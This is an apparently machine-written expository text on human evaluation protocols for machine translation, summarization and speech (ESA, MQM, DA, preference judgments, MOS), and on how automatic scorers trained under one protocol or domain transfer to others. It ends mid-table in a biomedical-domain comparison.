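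Under Error Span Annotation (ESA), raters mark errors as major or minor without categorizing them by type, then choose a score from 0 to 100 with the marks still visible. The marks are meant to make raters notice errors before scoring, and the usual ESA score isn't calculated from them.

*Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) introduced this protocol and compared it with MQM on English-to-German translations by 12 systems and one person. Each protocol had different raters, and two months later some of the raters annotated the same documents again.

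| | ESA | MQM |
|---|---|---|
| Different raters, Pearson correlation | 0.482 | 0.281 |
| Different raters, Kendall's tau | 0.254 | 0.116 |
| Same rater after two months, Pearson correlation | 0.403 | 0.189 |
| Same rater after two months, Kendall's tau | 0.149 | 0.207 |
| Typical time per segment | 34 seconds | 49 seconds |

ESA did better than MQM on three of the four agreement figures, although Kocmi and colleagues claim it did better on all four. The comparison between different raters is also biased towards ESA, because both ESA groups used the same interface, while the MQM figure comes from two campaigns with different interfaces. ESA's cost advantage is clearer. The MQM experts earned twice the hourly wage of the ESA raters, so at these speeds an MQM segment costs nearly three times as much as an ESA segment. Kocmi and colleagues estimate that an MQM segment can cost up to ten times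 as much as a DA segment. They could not repeat the DA ratings to get a comparable agreement figure, but they describe DA agreement as generally low.

Raters often disagree about where the errors are. When MQM experts returned to the same translations after two months, only 29.3% of their marks overlapped, and 11.6% also matched in severity and category. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) compared different raters on much larger sets of WMT data using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Researchers often require at least 0.667 before drawing even tentative conclusions. Agreement on the 2023 MQM scores was below this value for both language pairs, and agreement on the 2025 ESA scores was below it for nearly all language pairs and domains. Almaghout and colleagues acknowledge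 that 0.667 may be unrealistic for such a subjective task.

The main exception was English to Egyptian Arabic, where alpha exceeded 0.90. About 60% of those translations were in Modern Standard Arabic instead, and raters had to score them zero for being in the wrong variety. The raters agreed because most of the decisions were easy, so the high alpha is not evidence that ESA works better for Arabic.

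### When a change of protocol is harmless

Suppose a new protocol changes every score x to g(x), where g is a strictly increasing function. The ranking of individual outputs then stays the same, as does any measure that depends only on that ranking, such as Kendall's tau. However, the ranking of systems by average score can change. In the following example, each system has two translations and g is the square root.

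| | Old scores | Old average | New scores | New average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 50, 50 | 50 | 7.07, 7.07 | 7.07 |
| System B | 90, 20 | 55 | 9.49, 4.47 | 6.98 |

On the old scale, B is 40 points ahead on one translation and 30 behind on the other, so it wins overall. The new scores are the square roots of the old ones, which shrinks differences at the top of the scale more than those at the bottom. B is now 2.42 ahead and 2.60 behind, so it loses overall, even though the ranking of the individual translations hasn't changed.

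A linear rescaling, g(x) = ax + b with a positive a, can't reverse the order of two systems' average scores, because it turns the old average m into am + b for every system. Any other rescaling can reverse the order for some scores. For example, suppose one system scores 40 and 60 and another scores 50 and 50, so their averages are equal. If the new scale makes the step from 40 to 50 larger than the step from 50 to 60, the second system moves ahead. If the first system had started with a small enough lead, the two would have swapped places.

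However, if system A's scores, sorted from highest to lowest, are each at least as high as system B's score at the same rank, A's average stays at least as high as B's under any increasing g. In the table, B has both the best and the worst translation, so neither system meets this condition.

Real protocols differ in more than scale. In the English-to-German data, raters found no errors in 30.8% of cases under MQM but gave a full 100 in only 5.2% under DA, so MQM produces many ties that DA would break. MQM scores also depend on length. Kocmi and colleagues point out that a translation with two major errors scores −10, and repeating the whole text would lower the score to −20 without changing the quality. Long segments can therefore count for more in an MQM average than in a DA average.

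### When protocols weigh errors differently

Suppose a concert announcement is translated twice. Translation A reads naturally but calls the cellist a violinist, which is a major error. Translation B gets every fact right but contains four minor errors: a wrong article, an awkward word order, an idiom translated too literally and a word that is too formal. Under MQM, A scores −5 and B scores −4, so B is better. A rater with a slider might give A 80 and B 70, because B is clumsy throughout. The same could happen under ESA, even if the raters mark exactly the same errors as the MQM experts.

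The MQM result depends on the weight of a major error. If a major error subtracts w points, A scores −w and B still scores −4, so A scores higher for any w below 4. One translation scores higher than another under every choice of positive weights only if it has fewer errors of one severity and no more of the other. The same rule applies to systems, using their average error counts. Changing the weights can therefore reverse the ranking of individual outputs and of systems.

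In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin et al., 2026), whether Claude 3.5 or a human translator ranked higher depended on how the same errors were scored. Thirteen professional translators marked errors in English-to-Russian translations by seven systems and one person, rating each error's severity from 1 to 5. To compute an MQM score, the researchers counted levels 4 and 5 as major errors and levels 2 and 3 as minor ones. Claude 3.5 then had 9.27 error points and the human translation 9.38, so Claude was ahead. When the researchers added up the severity levels instead, the human translation was ahead, with 12.15 points to Claude's 12.56, though this difference was not statistically significant.

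### Changing the raters

Freitag and colleagues tested how much the rankings depend on the raters and how much on the scale. They used 1,418 English-to-German and 2,000 Chinese-to-English segments from WMT 2020, with ten translations of each. People wrote three of the German translations and two of the English ones. For each language pair, six professional translators marked errors under MQM, and six others graded the translations from 0 to 6. Each translation received three ratings from each group. Crowd workers also used the 0-to-6 scale, with one rating per translation. The table shows how some of the German translations ranked among the ten.

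| Translation | WMT 2020, DA | Crowd, 0 to 6 | Professionals, 0 to 6 | Professionals, MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Human A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Human P (paraphrase) | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Tohoku-AIP-NTT | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| OPPO | 2 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Tencent | 6 | 4 | 6 | 7 |

No system in either language pair moved more than one place in the ranking when professionals used MQM instead of the 0-to-6 scale. Replacing professionals with crowd workers on the same scale had a larger effect. In Chinese to English, the crowd ranked the system THUNLP first and one of the human translations seventh, while professionals ranked them seventh and second. Noise probably explains some of this, since the crowd gave fewer ratings, but it is a less plausible explanation for the crowd's low ranking of Human P, a translation that linguists had written by rewording an existing one as much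 as possible. Freitag and colleagues suspect that crowd workers prefer literal translations because these are easier to check.

The original WMT ratings differ from MQM in more than one way. Researchers and translators graded the German output against the source, while crowd workers graded the English output against a reference. Many translations had no usable WMT rating. The WMT and MQM system rankings correlated weakly for English to German and negatively for Chinese to English, but this result can't show which of the differences caused the disagreement.

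Even the two groups of professionals agreed much less about single translations than about systems, with a Kendall's tau of about 0.5 between their segment scores. Two protocols that rank systems similarly are therefore not interchangeable for judging single translations.

The ESA study supports the same conclusion. Kocmi and colleagues compared WMT's original 2023 MQM ratings with three other sets: ESA ratings, MQM ratings by new experts, and WMT's existing DA ratings. The ESA and new MQM ratings each ordered 94.9% of the 78 system pairs the same way as the original MQM ratings, while the DA ratings matched on fewer pairs. The results were different for single segments.

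| Ratings compared with the original MQM scores | Kendall's tau, single segments |
|---|---|
| ESA, first group of raters | 0.227 |
| ESA, second group of raters | 0.250 |
| DA | 0.209 |
| MQM, new experts | 0.189 |

The new experts followed the same protocol as the original ones, yet their segment scores were the least similar to the originals. They marked 0.53 errors per segment, compared with 3.37 for the original experts. Kocmi and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to the different groups of annotators.

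Popov and colleagues found a similar gap for ESA. In the English-to-Russian data, WMT's raters marked 0.65 errors per segment, and the researchers' own ESA raters marked 3.34. WMT's raters typically spent 34 seconds on a segment, while the new raters spent about two and a half minutes. The instructions also differed slightly, because the new raters had extra examples of typical errors in Russian translations. The slower ratings separated the systems much better. A significance test on WMT's ESA scores for these texts put seven of the eight translations in one group, while the new scores divided the eight into six groups.

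### Rating replies and comparing them

Raters can grade each chatbot reply separately or choose between two replies. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both kinds of judgement on replies by Alpaca-7B, a small language model. They converted the ratings into choices, so that a reply rated 5 beat one rated 4, and compared these with the direct choices. The two protocols gave different results for 59.4% of 500 pairs judged by people and for 58% of about 42,000 pairs judged by GPT-3.5.

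Most of these conflicts involved ties. In 45.0% of the human comparisons, one protocol produced a tie and the other a winner, while the protocols picked opposite winners in only 14.2%. Among pairs where both protocols produced a winner, they disagreed about a third of the time.

Some disagreement would also occur if people repeated the same task. Bansal and colleagues compared a fourth annotator's direct choices with the majority choice of three others. Agreement was 62.7%, with half credit when only one side called a tie. The same rule gives 40.6% + 45.0%/2 = 63.1% agreement between ratings and direct choices. People's ratings therefore matched the direct choices about as well as one person's direct choices matched other people's. Annotators' answers may have been combined differently for the two figures, but the headline figure of 59.4% clearly overstates how much of the conflict is due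 to the protocol.

A further experiment provides better evidence that the protocol matters. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its direct choices, then used each to select the best of 64 Alpaca replies to 553 new instructions. People compared the selected replies with those of an older OpenAI model. When they chose between replies directly, the replies selected by the choice-trained model won 45.1% of the time, compared with 39.2% for the ratings-trained model and 33.9% for random Alpaca replies. When people rated the replies separately, the choice-trained model improved on random replies by 4.3 points and the ratings-trained model by 5. The choice-trained model's lead of almost six points had disappeared, although the 0.7-point difference is too small to establish that the order reversed.

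Annotators may agree more easily when they compare outputs directly than when they grade each one separately. In *FiRE*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had three annotators compare pairs of Chinese translations on faithfulness, fluency, style and overall quality. Chance-corrected agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was between 0.57 and 0.81. Gao and colleagues believe that comparing two translations on an explicit criterion is simpler than grading each one. However, they did not collect separate grades for the same translations, and they had trained their annotators in several pilot rounds, so the comparison format may not fully explain the agreement.

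### The other outputs in the test

A person's grade for one output also depends on what else they grade. Raters of synthesized speech tend to use the whole scale even when all the samples are good, which researchers call range-equalizing bias. In *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) measured this bias by repeating parts of an earlier listening test, in which listeners had rated 187 systems from 1 to 5. They repeated it with only the top 93, 46, 23 and 11 systems by original mean opinion score. Two hundred new listeners each heard one of these selections.

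When listeners heard only the top 11 systems, the worst of them scored 1.28 points lower than in the original test. These listeners gave many ratings of 1, which none of the 11 had received originally. Some of the best systems scored slightly higher than before, so the new listeners were not just stricter in general. They retained some sense of absolute quality, because they still chose high ratings more often than low ones.

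The ranking of the top 11 changed as well.

| Systems in the new test | Spearman rank correlation with the original scores of the top 11 |
|---|---|
| 93 | 0.83 |
| 46 | 0.68 |
| 23 | 0.63 |
| 11 | 0.31 |

This decline is more likely to have occurred because the original test was too coarse to rank the best systems than because a narrower range reverses real differences in quality. In the original test, only two of the 55 pairs among the top 11 differed significantly, and both kept their order. The narrower tests probably detected differences that the original had missed. The smallest showed 25 significant differences, partly because each system received more ratings.

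A narrow test is therefore useful for ranking similar systems, but its scores can't be compared with those from another test. Published scores for the speech system Tacotron 2 fell from 4.53 in 2018 to 4.20 in 2020 and 3.01 in 2022. Cooper and Yamagishi suggest that stronger competitors may have contributed to the decline, though the studies also used different listeners, sentences and versions of the system. A developer who combines old and new listening tests may be training a scorer on labels that differ for speech of the same quality.

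### Should one protocol be the standard?

Freitag and colleagues argue that experts should explicitly mark the errors in a translation, as in MQM, because any grade depends on noticing them. A team can then calculate new scores for a new purpose without paying for new ratings, for instance by giving wrong terms a higher weight in medical texts. Raters who have to point to an error are also less likely to penalize a translation just because its wording is unusual. MQM marks on single segments are unreliable, but averages over many segments are more reliable. Freitag and colleagues estimate that 951 ratings per system for English to German, and 3,720 for Chinese to English, would produce a system ranking with an expected Kendall's tau of 0.9 against their full ranking.

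Critics of DA also point out that it can rank excellent human translations below machine output, and *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) cites this problem as a reason WMT adopted MQM. Kocmi and colleagues make a similar criticism but state that it assumes the human translation should rank first. That assumption is becoming harder to defend, because the professional translators in the Russian study rated the human translation below two machine translations for accuracy. Ranking a machine translation above a human one therefore does not by itself show that a protocol is faulty.

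MQM also has weaknesses. Its core version has 36 error subcategories, some of which overlap, and Popov and colleagues argue that this forces raters into arbitrary decisions. Its scores also depend mostly on accuracy, because raters classify most fluency errors as minor. In the 2020 data, counting only accuracy errors produced almost the same system ranking as the full score. ESA avoids the categories, but its guidelines also describe the scale's levels by how much meaning the translation preserves. Letting MQM raters mark two translations side by side raised their agreement in a study that Almaghout and colleagues cite.

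A better annotation protocol can reduce rater errors, but it can't determine how much each quality should count. In the Russian study, professional translators graded accuracy and fluency separately, from 1 to 100. The best machine translation system, Dubformer, scored 83.65 for accuracy and 84.08 for fluency, while the human translation scored 80.81 and 87.08. With equal weights, the human translation leads 83.94 to 83.87. If accuracy counts for 52% of the total, Dubformer leads. A company that translates contracts might give accuracy more weight than a publisher of novels would, so the two could accept the same grades and still rank the translations differently.

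## Scorers trained under one protocol and tested under another

When two protocols rank outputs differently, a scorer trained under one will lose some agreement with people who rate under the other. The loss can be smaller than the difference between the two sets of ratings suggests, because part of that difference is random error, which a scorer doesn't have to learn. Translation offers the best test, because WMT had no public MQM ratings until experts re-rated its 2020 translations. Scorers trained on earlier WMT data could therefore be tested on a protocol absent from that data.

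### From crowd grades to expert error marks

Freitag and colleagues compared the scorers submitted to the 2020 shared task with WMT's original ratings and then with the experts' MQM scores. The table shows the average Kendall's tau.

| | English to German, WMT ratings | English to German, MQM | Chinese to English, WMT ratings | Chinese to English, MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single segments | 0.170 | 0.228 | 0.159 | 0.298 |
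| Systems | 0.436 | 0.637 | 0.309 | 0.443 |
| Systems, overlap measures only | 0.467 | 0.676 | 0.514 | 0.343 |
| Systems, with human translations added | 0.387 | 0.123 | 0.426 | 0.159 |

On machine translations, the average scorer agreed better with the experts than with the WMT raters, for both segments and systems. Most scorers matched the experts' ranking of systems more closely than WMT's own ratings did. The system-level results cover only seven or eight systems per language pair, but *Results of the WMT21 Metrics Shared Task* (Freitag, Rei and colleagues, 2021) found the same pattern a year later with new translations.

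A scorer can agree with experts better than its own training labels do because training averages out random errors. Suppose each training grade y is the sum of a true score t and a random error e that averages zero for every translation. The expected squared error of a scorer f is then

E[(f − y)²] = E[(f − t)²] + var(e)

The last term doesn't depend on the scorer, so the scorer that best fits the noisy grades also best fits the noise-free grades. For example, suppose 400 training translations share the same flaw and all deserve a 60, but a single grade is typically off by 20 points. The average of the 400 grades will typically be within about one point of 60, since 20/√400 = 1, so a scorer that can recognize the flaw can learn to predict 60. Noisy labels mainly increase the number of examples that training requires.

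This explanation is plausible, but the 2020 comparison doesn't prove it. The averages include overlap measures such as BLEU and chrF, which aren't trained on ratings, and for English to German these improved as much as the other scorers. Noise in the test labels lowers every scorer's correlation, so cleaner test labels alone could produce much of the improvement.

Averaging also can't remove an error that most raters share. If crowd workers consistently prefer literal translations, t contains that preference and the scorer learns it. The 2021 results suggest, however, that WMT ratings did not cause the drop in the last row of the first table. In that row, experts placed the human translations clearly ahead of the machine output, and the scorers' average agreement with MQM fell sharply once those translations were included. The table below gives pairwise accuracy on news, measured against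 MQM over three language pairs.

| Scorer | Human ratings used in training | Machine translations only | Human translations added |
|---|---|---|---|
| tgt-regEMT | MQM | 0.773 | 0.694 |
| BLEURT-20 | WMT ratings from 2015 to 2019 | 0.753 | 0.718 |
| BERTScore | None | 0.745 | 0.621 |
| BLEU | None | 0.741 | 0.618 |
| COMET-MQM_2021 | DA, then MQM | 0.713 | 0.688 |
| src-regEMT | MQM | 0.494 | 0.415 |

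BLEURT-20 was trained only on older WMT ratings and some synthetic examples, yet it lost much less accuracy than BERTScore or BLEU when the human translations were added. If it had simply picked up a bias against human translations from WMT raters, it should have lost more.

BLEURT-20 also did better on news than COMET-MQM_2021, which was trained further on MQM scores. The two have different architectures, so this doesn't mean that MQM training is harmful. Other differences between scorers matter more than the label type, since both the best and the worst scorer in the table were trained on MQM scores.

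MQM itself varies between organizations. In 2021, Google's raters followed the same rules as for the 2020 translations. The translation company Unbabel rated the Russian output with no limit on errors and an extra "critical" severity, and it divided the error points by the number of tokens:

score = 100 × (1 − (10 × critical + 5 × major + minor) / tokens)

Unlike Google's formula, this one gives a flawed text the same score when the text is repeated. When both organizations rated translations of TED talks, their annotations agreed rather poorly, but the ranking of the scorers did not depend significantly on which annotations were used.

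### The same architecture with different labels

Zouhar and colleagues kept the architecture fixed by training COMET repeatedly with varying amounts of DA and MQM data, always starting with DA. The table shows Kendall's tau between COMET's scores and MQM scores for single segments of WMT text. An epoch is one pass through the data.

| | No MQM | 1 epoch of MQM | 2 epochs | 4 epochs | 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
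| No DA | 0.118 | 0.285 | 0.281 | 0.279 | 0.295 |
| 1 epoch of DA | 0.324 | 0.333 | 0.318 | 0.317 | 0.323 |
| 2 epochs of DA | 0.326 | 0.337 | 0.323 | 0.323 | 0.325 |
| 4 epochs of DA | 0.322 | 0.335 | 0.323 | 0.322 | 0.321 |
| 8 epochs of DA | 0.311 | 0.335 | 0.324 | 0.322 | 0.316 |

The test used MQM annotations, but one epoch of training on DA alone produced a higher tau (0.324) than one epoch on MQM alone (0.285). DA training also did better on biomedical texts (0.282 against 0.234).

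Training for one epoch on MQM data after DA data improved results in all four cases, by 0.009 to 0.024. A second epoch removed some or all of that gain, most likely because the scorer had begun to overfit the MQM examples, although the differences are small enough that they may be partly due to chance.

The experiment doesn't establish that a DA grade is more informative than an MQM score, because the DA stage probably contained far more translations. WMT has collected DA for many more years and languages. More passes over the MQM data barely helped, with eight epochs reaching only 0.295, so the gap is unlikely to come from too little training time but could come from too few distinct examples. Separating the effect of the protocol from that of the amount of data would require training on equal numbers of DA and MQM labels for the same translations.

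### One model for two kinds of score

Developers who expect a test to use several protocols can train a scorer to predict more than one kind of score. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, took this approach because the 2025 shared task used MQM for some language pairs and ESA for others. They started from Gemma 3, an open language model by Google, and added a layer that outputs a single number. They then trained it in two stages:

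1. In the first stage, the model learns from DA grades collected between 2015 and 2023. The researchers convert these to z-scores, average them for each segment and reverse the sign, so that lower is better, as with MQM error points.
2. In the second stage, half the human-rated examples have MQM scores and half have DA grades. This time the DA grades are raw, but rescaled to the range of MQM. A line in the input states the score type, "MQM" for the MQM examples and "ESA" for the DA examples.

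Both stages also include a few artificial examples of bad translations. Users of the model choose the tag and convert the output back to the corresponding scale.

The DA examples have the "ESA" tag because ESA ratings existed only for 2024, and the researchers kept those for validation. DA and ESA use the same scale and have similar score distributions. MetricX-25 therefore learned to predict ESA scores without any in its training data.

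The earlier concert announcement illustrates why a tag could help. Translation A had one major error, and translation B had four minor ones. Suppose that, on a common scale where lower is better, A gets 5 points and B gets 4 under MQM, while their overall ESA grades of 80 and 70 convert to 5 and 7.5. Without a tag, the model sees the same input for a translation under both protocols, so it minimizes squared error by predicting the average of the two scores, which is 5 for A and 5.75 for B. It would then rank A first under both protocols, which is wrong for MQM. With the tag, the inputs differ, so the model can learn to rank B first for MQM and A first for ESA.

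Juraska and colleagues compared five training recipes on the 2024 ratings. The table's MQM columns are averages over three language pairs, and its ESA columns are averages over nine. Segment results are tie-calibrated accuracy, and system results are soft pairwise accuracy, both multiplied by 100.

| Training | Segments, MQM | Segments, ESA | Systems, MQM | Systems, ESA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA only | 57.80 | 54.72 | 86.79 | 87.65 |
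| MQM only | 59.96 | 54.20 | 84.68 | 86.45 |
| DA and MQM mixed, with tag | 59.93 | 54.91 | 84.92 | 87.80 |
| DA, then MQM | 60.80 | 55.00 | 85.89 | 85.74 |
| DA, then DA and MQM mixed, with tag | 61.05 | 55.14 | 85.80 | 87.08 |

The final recipe was the best at scoring single segments under both protocols. Mixing DA back into the second stage also raised system-level agreement with ESA from 85.74 to 87.08 and left agreement with MQM almost unchanged.

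For ranking systems, however, training on DA alone was at least as good as the final recipe. It had the highest average on the MQM pairs, mostly because of a strong result for English to Spanish, and was slightly ahead on ESA too. Each recipe was run only once, so differences of a point or less may be due to chance. The researchers also used the 2024 MQM data to choose which version of each model to keep, which could slightly inflate the MQM results. None of the five recipes mixed the labels without a tag, so the tag's contribution is unknown.

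On segments with MQM ratings, MetricX-25 did better when trained on MQM labels alone than on DA labels alone, whereas COMET did better with DA labels alone. MetricX-25 had four years of MQM data and a much larger pretrained model, which may need fewer labels to learn a protocol. The two studies also measured segment agreement differently. Both found that training on DA first and MQM second works better for single segments than training on either kind of label alone. A team with many old grades therefore has good reason to keep them when it starts collecting error annotations.

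### When protocols measure different things

Averaging out noise helps only if both protocols measure roughly the same quality. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, found a case in summarization where they don't. The researchers had crowd workers from the same pool rate summaries of 100 news articles by 12 systems, under four protocols:

- Under "Prior", raters graded a summary from 1 to 5 without seeing the article.
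- Under "Ref-free", they saw the article and graded how well the summary covered its important information.
- Under "Ref-based", they graded how similar the summary's content was to that of a reference summary.
- Under the Atomic Content Unit (ACU) protocol, they checked which facts from the reference appeared in the summary.

For the ACU protocol, the researchers first split each reference into short statements of single facts. The basic score is the share of these facts that raters find in the summary. Since a longer summary can include more facts simply by being long, a normalized version multiplies this share by a penalty when the summary is longer than the reference:

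penalty = exp((1 − summary length / reference length) / α)

With α = 2, the value used for these articles, a summary that contains 6 of 10 facts but is 50% longer than its reference scores 0.6 × exp(−0.25) = 0.47.

Asking about single facts made raters much more consistent. Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.76 in the full ACU data collection, compared with 0.22 to 0.35 for the three protocols that used grades. The protocols differed in more than consistency, and the next table shows how strongly the systems' average scores correlated between them.

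| | Correlation with Ref-free | Correlation with Ref-based | Correlation with summary length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.926 | −0.061 | 0.833 |
| Ref-free | | −0.247 | 0.875 |
| Ref-based | −0.247 | | −0.550 |
| ACU, normalized | −0.093 | 0.762 | −0.296 |

Raters who saw the article ranked the systems almost exactly as raters who hadn't seen it, and both groups favoured systems that wrote longer summaries. The correlation between the Ref-free and Ref-based averages was −0.247, which can't be distinguished from zero with 12 systems. A scorer that reproduced the Ref-free averages perfectly would still be useless for predicting the Ref-based ones.

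The best automatic scorer also depended on the protocol. ROUGE-1 counts words shared with the reference, and Lite3Pyramid checks facts automatically. The table lists their system-level Kendall's tau, with BERTScore's for comparison.

| | Prior | Ref-free | Ref-based | ACU, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | −0.061 | −0.212 | 0.840 | 0.636 |
| BERTScore | −0.091 | −0.182 | 0.779 | 0.485 |
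| Lite3Pyramid | 0.576 | 0.667 | −0.168 | 0.121 |

Of the ten scorers compared, Lite3Pyramid was the best under Ref-free and the worst under Ref-based. Its low agreement with the normalized ACU scores is surprising for a scorer that checks facts, and may be due to the length penalty. Its tau against the ACU scores without the penalty was 0.849. That figure comes from a separate comparison on 500 articles, so the penalty may not explain the whole difference, but the result illustrates how much a formula applied after the rating can affect agreement.

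The ranking of language models also changed with the protocol. Among four systems in another comparison, GPT-3 had the highest Ref-free grade (3.76 out of 5) but the lowest ACU score (0.268). BRIO, a smaller model trained for summarization, had the highest ACU score (0.429) but the third-highest Ref-free grade. Raters without the article also graded GPT-3 highest, so its Ref-free grade may reflect a general liking for its style more than its coverage of the articles.

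Liu and colleagues warn that language models trained on human feedback may overfit to such general preferences. They mean models that write summaries, but the same risk would apply to a scorer trained on Ref-free grades. Such a scorer could learn to reward length and still agree well with new raters who follow the same instructions. They advise choosing the human protocol according to the quality a scorer is meant to measure, and in particular testing reference-based scorers against reference-based ratings.

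Someone who wants to know which summaries readers like could argue that the Ref-free grades are the right standard and that the references are poor. Raters did grade the reference summaries below those of all four systems. The better standard depends on what the summaries are for, so the study can't settle the question. It does show that collecting more Ref-free grades wouldn't make a scorer agree more closely with the Ref-based grades.

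### Speech predictors in a new listening test

Every new listening test changes the protocol somewhat, because the listeners and the range of systems differ even if the instructions stay the same. Cooper, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization Ability of MOS Prediction Networks*, measured how this affects scorers that predict mean opinion scores (MOS). They trained the scorers on English speech from 187 systems, with eight ratings per sample, and applied them to three other tests. They did this both zero-shot, with no ratings from the new test, and after fine-tuning on a third of its data.

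The table shows single-sample results for a scorer based on the smaller version of wav2vec 2.0, a model pretrained on unlabelled speech. The error is the mean squared error for scores on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Listening test | Error, zero-shot | Error, fine-tuned | Rank correlation, zero-shot | Rank correlation, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test, new samples | 0.227 | | 0.866 | |
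| English, "human or machine?" | 1.498 | 1.073 | 0.491 | 0.558 |
| Chinese | 3.672 | 0.356 | 0.559 | 0.840 |
| Japanese | 1.200 | 0.352 | 0.423 | 0.667 |

The first new test is the closest to a pure change of protocol, because the language is still English. Its listeners judged on a scale from 1 to 10 whether a sample came from a machine or a person, and the researchers converted the answers to the usual scale. Most samples had only one rating, which would limit even a perfect scorer's correlation with the ratings. The other two tests changed both the language and the listeners, so their results don't show how much each change mattered.

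On the Chinese test, the zero-shot predictions were typically off by almost two points, mostly because they were on the wrong scale. If a scorer's predictions have a linear correlation of r with the ratings, the best linear rescaling reduces their mean squared error to var(y)(1 − r²), where var(y) is the variance of the ratings. The best fine-tuned scorer had an error of 0.235 and an r of 0.879. Its error can't be below that minimum, so the variance is at most 0.235/(1 − 0.879²) = 1.03. The zero-shot scorer in the table had an r of 0.553, so the best rescaling would leave an error of at most 1.03 × (1 − 0.553²) = 0.72. Rescaling would therefore remove at least four fifths of its original error of 3.672.

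Fine-tuning halved the remaining error to 0.356 and raised the rank correlation from 0.559 to 0.840. A linear rescaling with a positive slope cannot change rank correlation, so fine-tuning did more than correct the scale. But it can also make a scorer worse. On the Japanese test, it lowered the rank correlation of a multilingual version of wav2vec from 0.480 to 0.379.

A scorer with a smaller error can also rank samples less accurately. MOSNet, an older scorer, had a much smaller zero-shot error than the wav2vec scorer on the Chinese test (0.823 against 3.672) but ranked the samples less well (0.402 against 0.559). MOSNet tended to predict values in a narrow range, which avoids large errors but doesn't help separate good samples from bad ones.

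A year later, *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2022* (Huang, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) reported a competition that used the same Chinese listening test. The 15 teams in this track could train on the large English data set but had only 136 labelled Chinese samples. Thirteen teams and all three baseline scorers still ranked the systems very well, with system-level rank correlations above 0.90, but their squared errors ranged from 0.030 to 0.538. One team's scorer had an error of 0.538 but a rank correlation of 0.970, slightly higher than the 0.952 of another team's scorer, whose error was only 0.048.

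The organizers concluded that a scorer can learn relative rankings from a large data set, but that predicting exact scores for a new listening test remains difficult with so few labels. The winning team got more labels by running its own listening test on the unlabelled samples. On single samples, the organizers' wav2vec baseline reached a rank correlation of 0.849, about the same as the fine-tuned scorer in the table above, which had trained on roughly three times as many Chinese samples.

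Scorers can make larger errors on ratings from new listeners even within one test. In the main, English part of the competition, 16 of the 21 teams had significantly larger errors on samples rated by listeners absent from the training data. None of the teams and only one baseline had significantly larger errors on unfamiliar speech systems.

These scorers are now several years old, but experts still advise caution. *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues, 2025) advises reviewers that a predictor's training data should come from a domain reasonably close to the speech under evaluation. It also recommends labeling the scores "predicted MOS" (mean opinion score), because they are not opinions given by people.

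### When the ranking survives

The three fields differ mainly in how closely the old and new protocols agree once random error is removed. Let ρ be the correlation between the true scores under the two protocols. By the attenuation formula, a scorer that had learned the old true scores perfectly would correlate with the new labels at

ρ × √(reliability of the new labels)

Noise in the old labels does not appear in this formula. It makes the old true scores harder to learn, but enough examples can compensate. This is why DA grades can be good training data for a scorer tested on MQM, even though the two sets of ratings agree poorly on single translations. In summarization, ρ itself seems close to zero for ranking systems by Ref-free and Ref-based ratings, so more labels of the old kind can't help.

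Low agreement between two sets of ratings is therefore ambiguous, and averaging the ratings can help explain it. Professionals' MQM scores and 0-to-6 grades agreed only moderately on single translations but produced nearly the same ranking of systems, which suggests that much of the disagreement was noise or differences that cancelled out. The summarization ratings produced unrelated rankings even though they were averaged over 100 articles. But system-level averages can't establish that two protocols agree about individual outputs, and MetricX-25's results for single segments suggest that MQM labels still add something at that level.

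Because ρ measures only how well a scorer ranks systems, scorers in the speech competition could have a nearly perfect ρ and still predict the wrong scores. This does no harm if a company only wants to know which of two voices is better, but it matters if the company releases every voice with a predicted score above 4.

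## Scorers applied to an unfamiliar domain or language

Even if this year's raters followed last year's instructions, the team's scorer, which learned from news, would still have to grade medical texts. Researchers call this a change of domain, but they use the word "domain" in several ways. *Toward Domain-Specific Machine Translation and Quality Estimation Systems* (Pourmostafa Roshan Sharami, 2026) distinguishes a text's topic, its genre (including style and structure), and its provenance (the source or data set it comes from). The dissertation relies on provenance because a topic label such as "medical" covers both clinical reports and public health texts. A new data set often differs from the old one in all three respects, so a scorer may fail on medical texts because of their style rather than their subject.

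### The biomedical experiment

The organizers of WMT's 2022 competition for scorers tested them on news, e-commerce, social media and conversation, and described the trained ones as "not only better, but also robust to different domains". Zouhar and colleagues questioned this claim because WMT often keeps the same domains from year to year, and most scorers are trained on old WMT ratings. So they built a test from biomedical abstracts, using translations by 21 systems in 11 language pairs.

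The published translations of such abstracts make poor references because non-native writers or machines may have produced them. Professional translators wrote new references, other linguists marked the errors, and another group corrected them. Linguists with biomedical experience then annotated the systems' output using MQM, producing about 25,000 segment ratings. The same annotator rated all the translations of a document, so a strict annotator could not put one system at a disadvantage on that document.

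The new data differ from WMT's in more than vocabulary.

| | WMT 2022 | Biomedical |
|---|---|---|
| Segments without errors | 45% | 72% |
| Average MQM score of segments with errors | −4.1 | −7.6 |
| Fluency errors, share of all errors | 47% | 66% |
| Accuracy errors, share of all errors | 44% | 18% |

The two sets have almost the same average score over all segments (0.55 × −4.1 = −2.3 and 0.28 × −7.6 = −2.1), but the biomedical errors fall in fewer segments. So far more biomedical translations share a perfect score, which is one reason not to compare raw correlations between the two sets. Zouhar and colleagues therefore subtracted the average correlation of the surface measures BLEU, chrF, and TER (which counts the edits needed to turn the output into the reference) from each scorer's correlation in the same domain. The table gives Kendall's tau for single segments and the gain over that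 average.

| Scorer | Tau, WMT | Tau, biomedical | Gain, WMT | Gain, biomedical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of surface measures | 0.142 | 0.168 | | |
| BERTScore | 0.216 | 0.227 | 0.074 | 0.059 |
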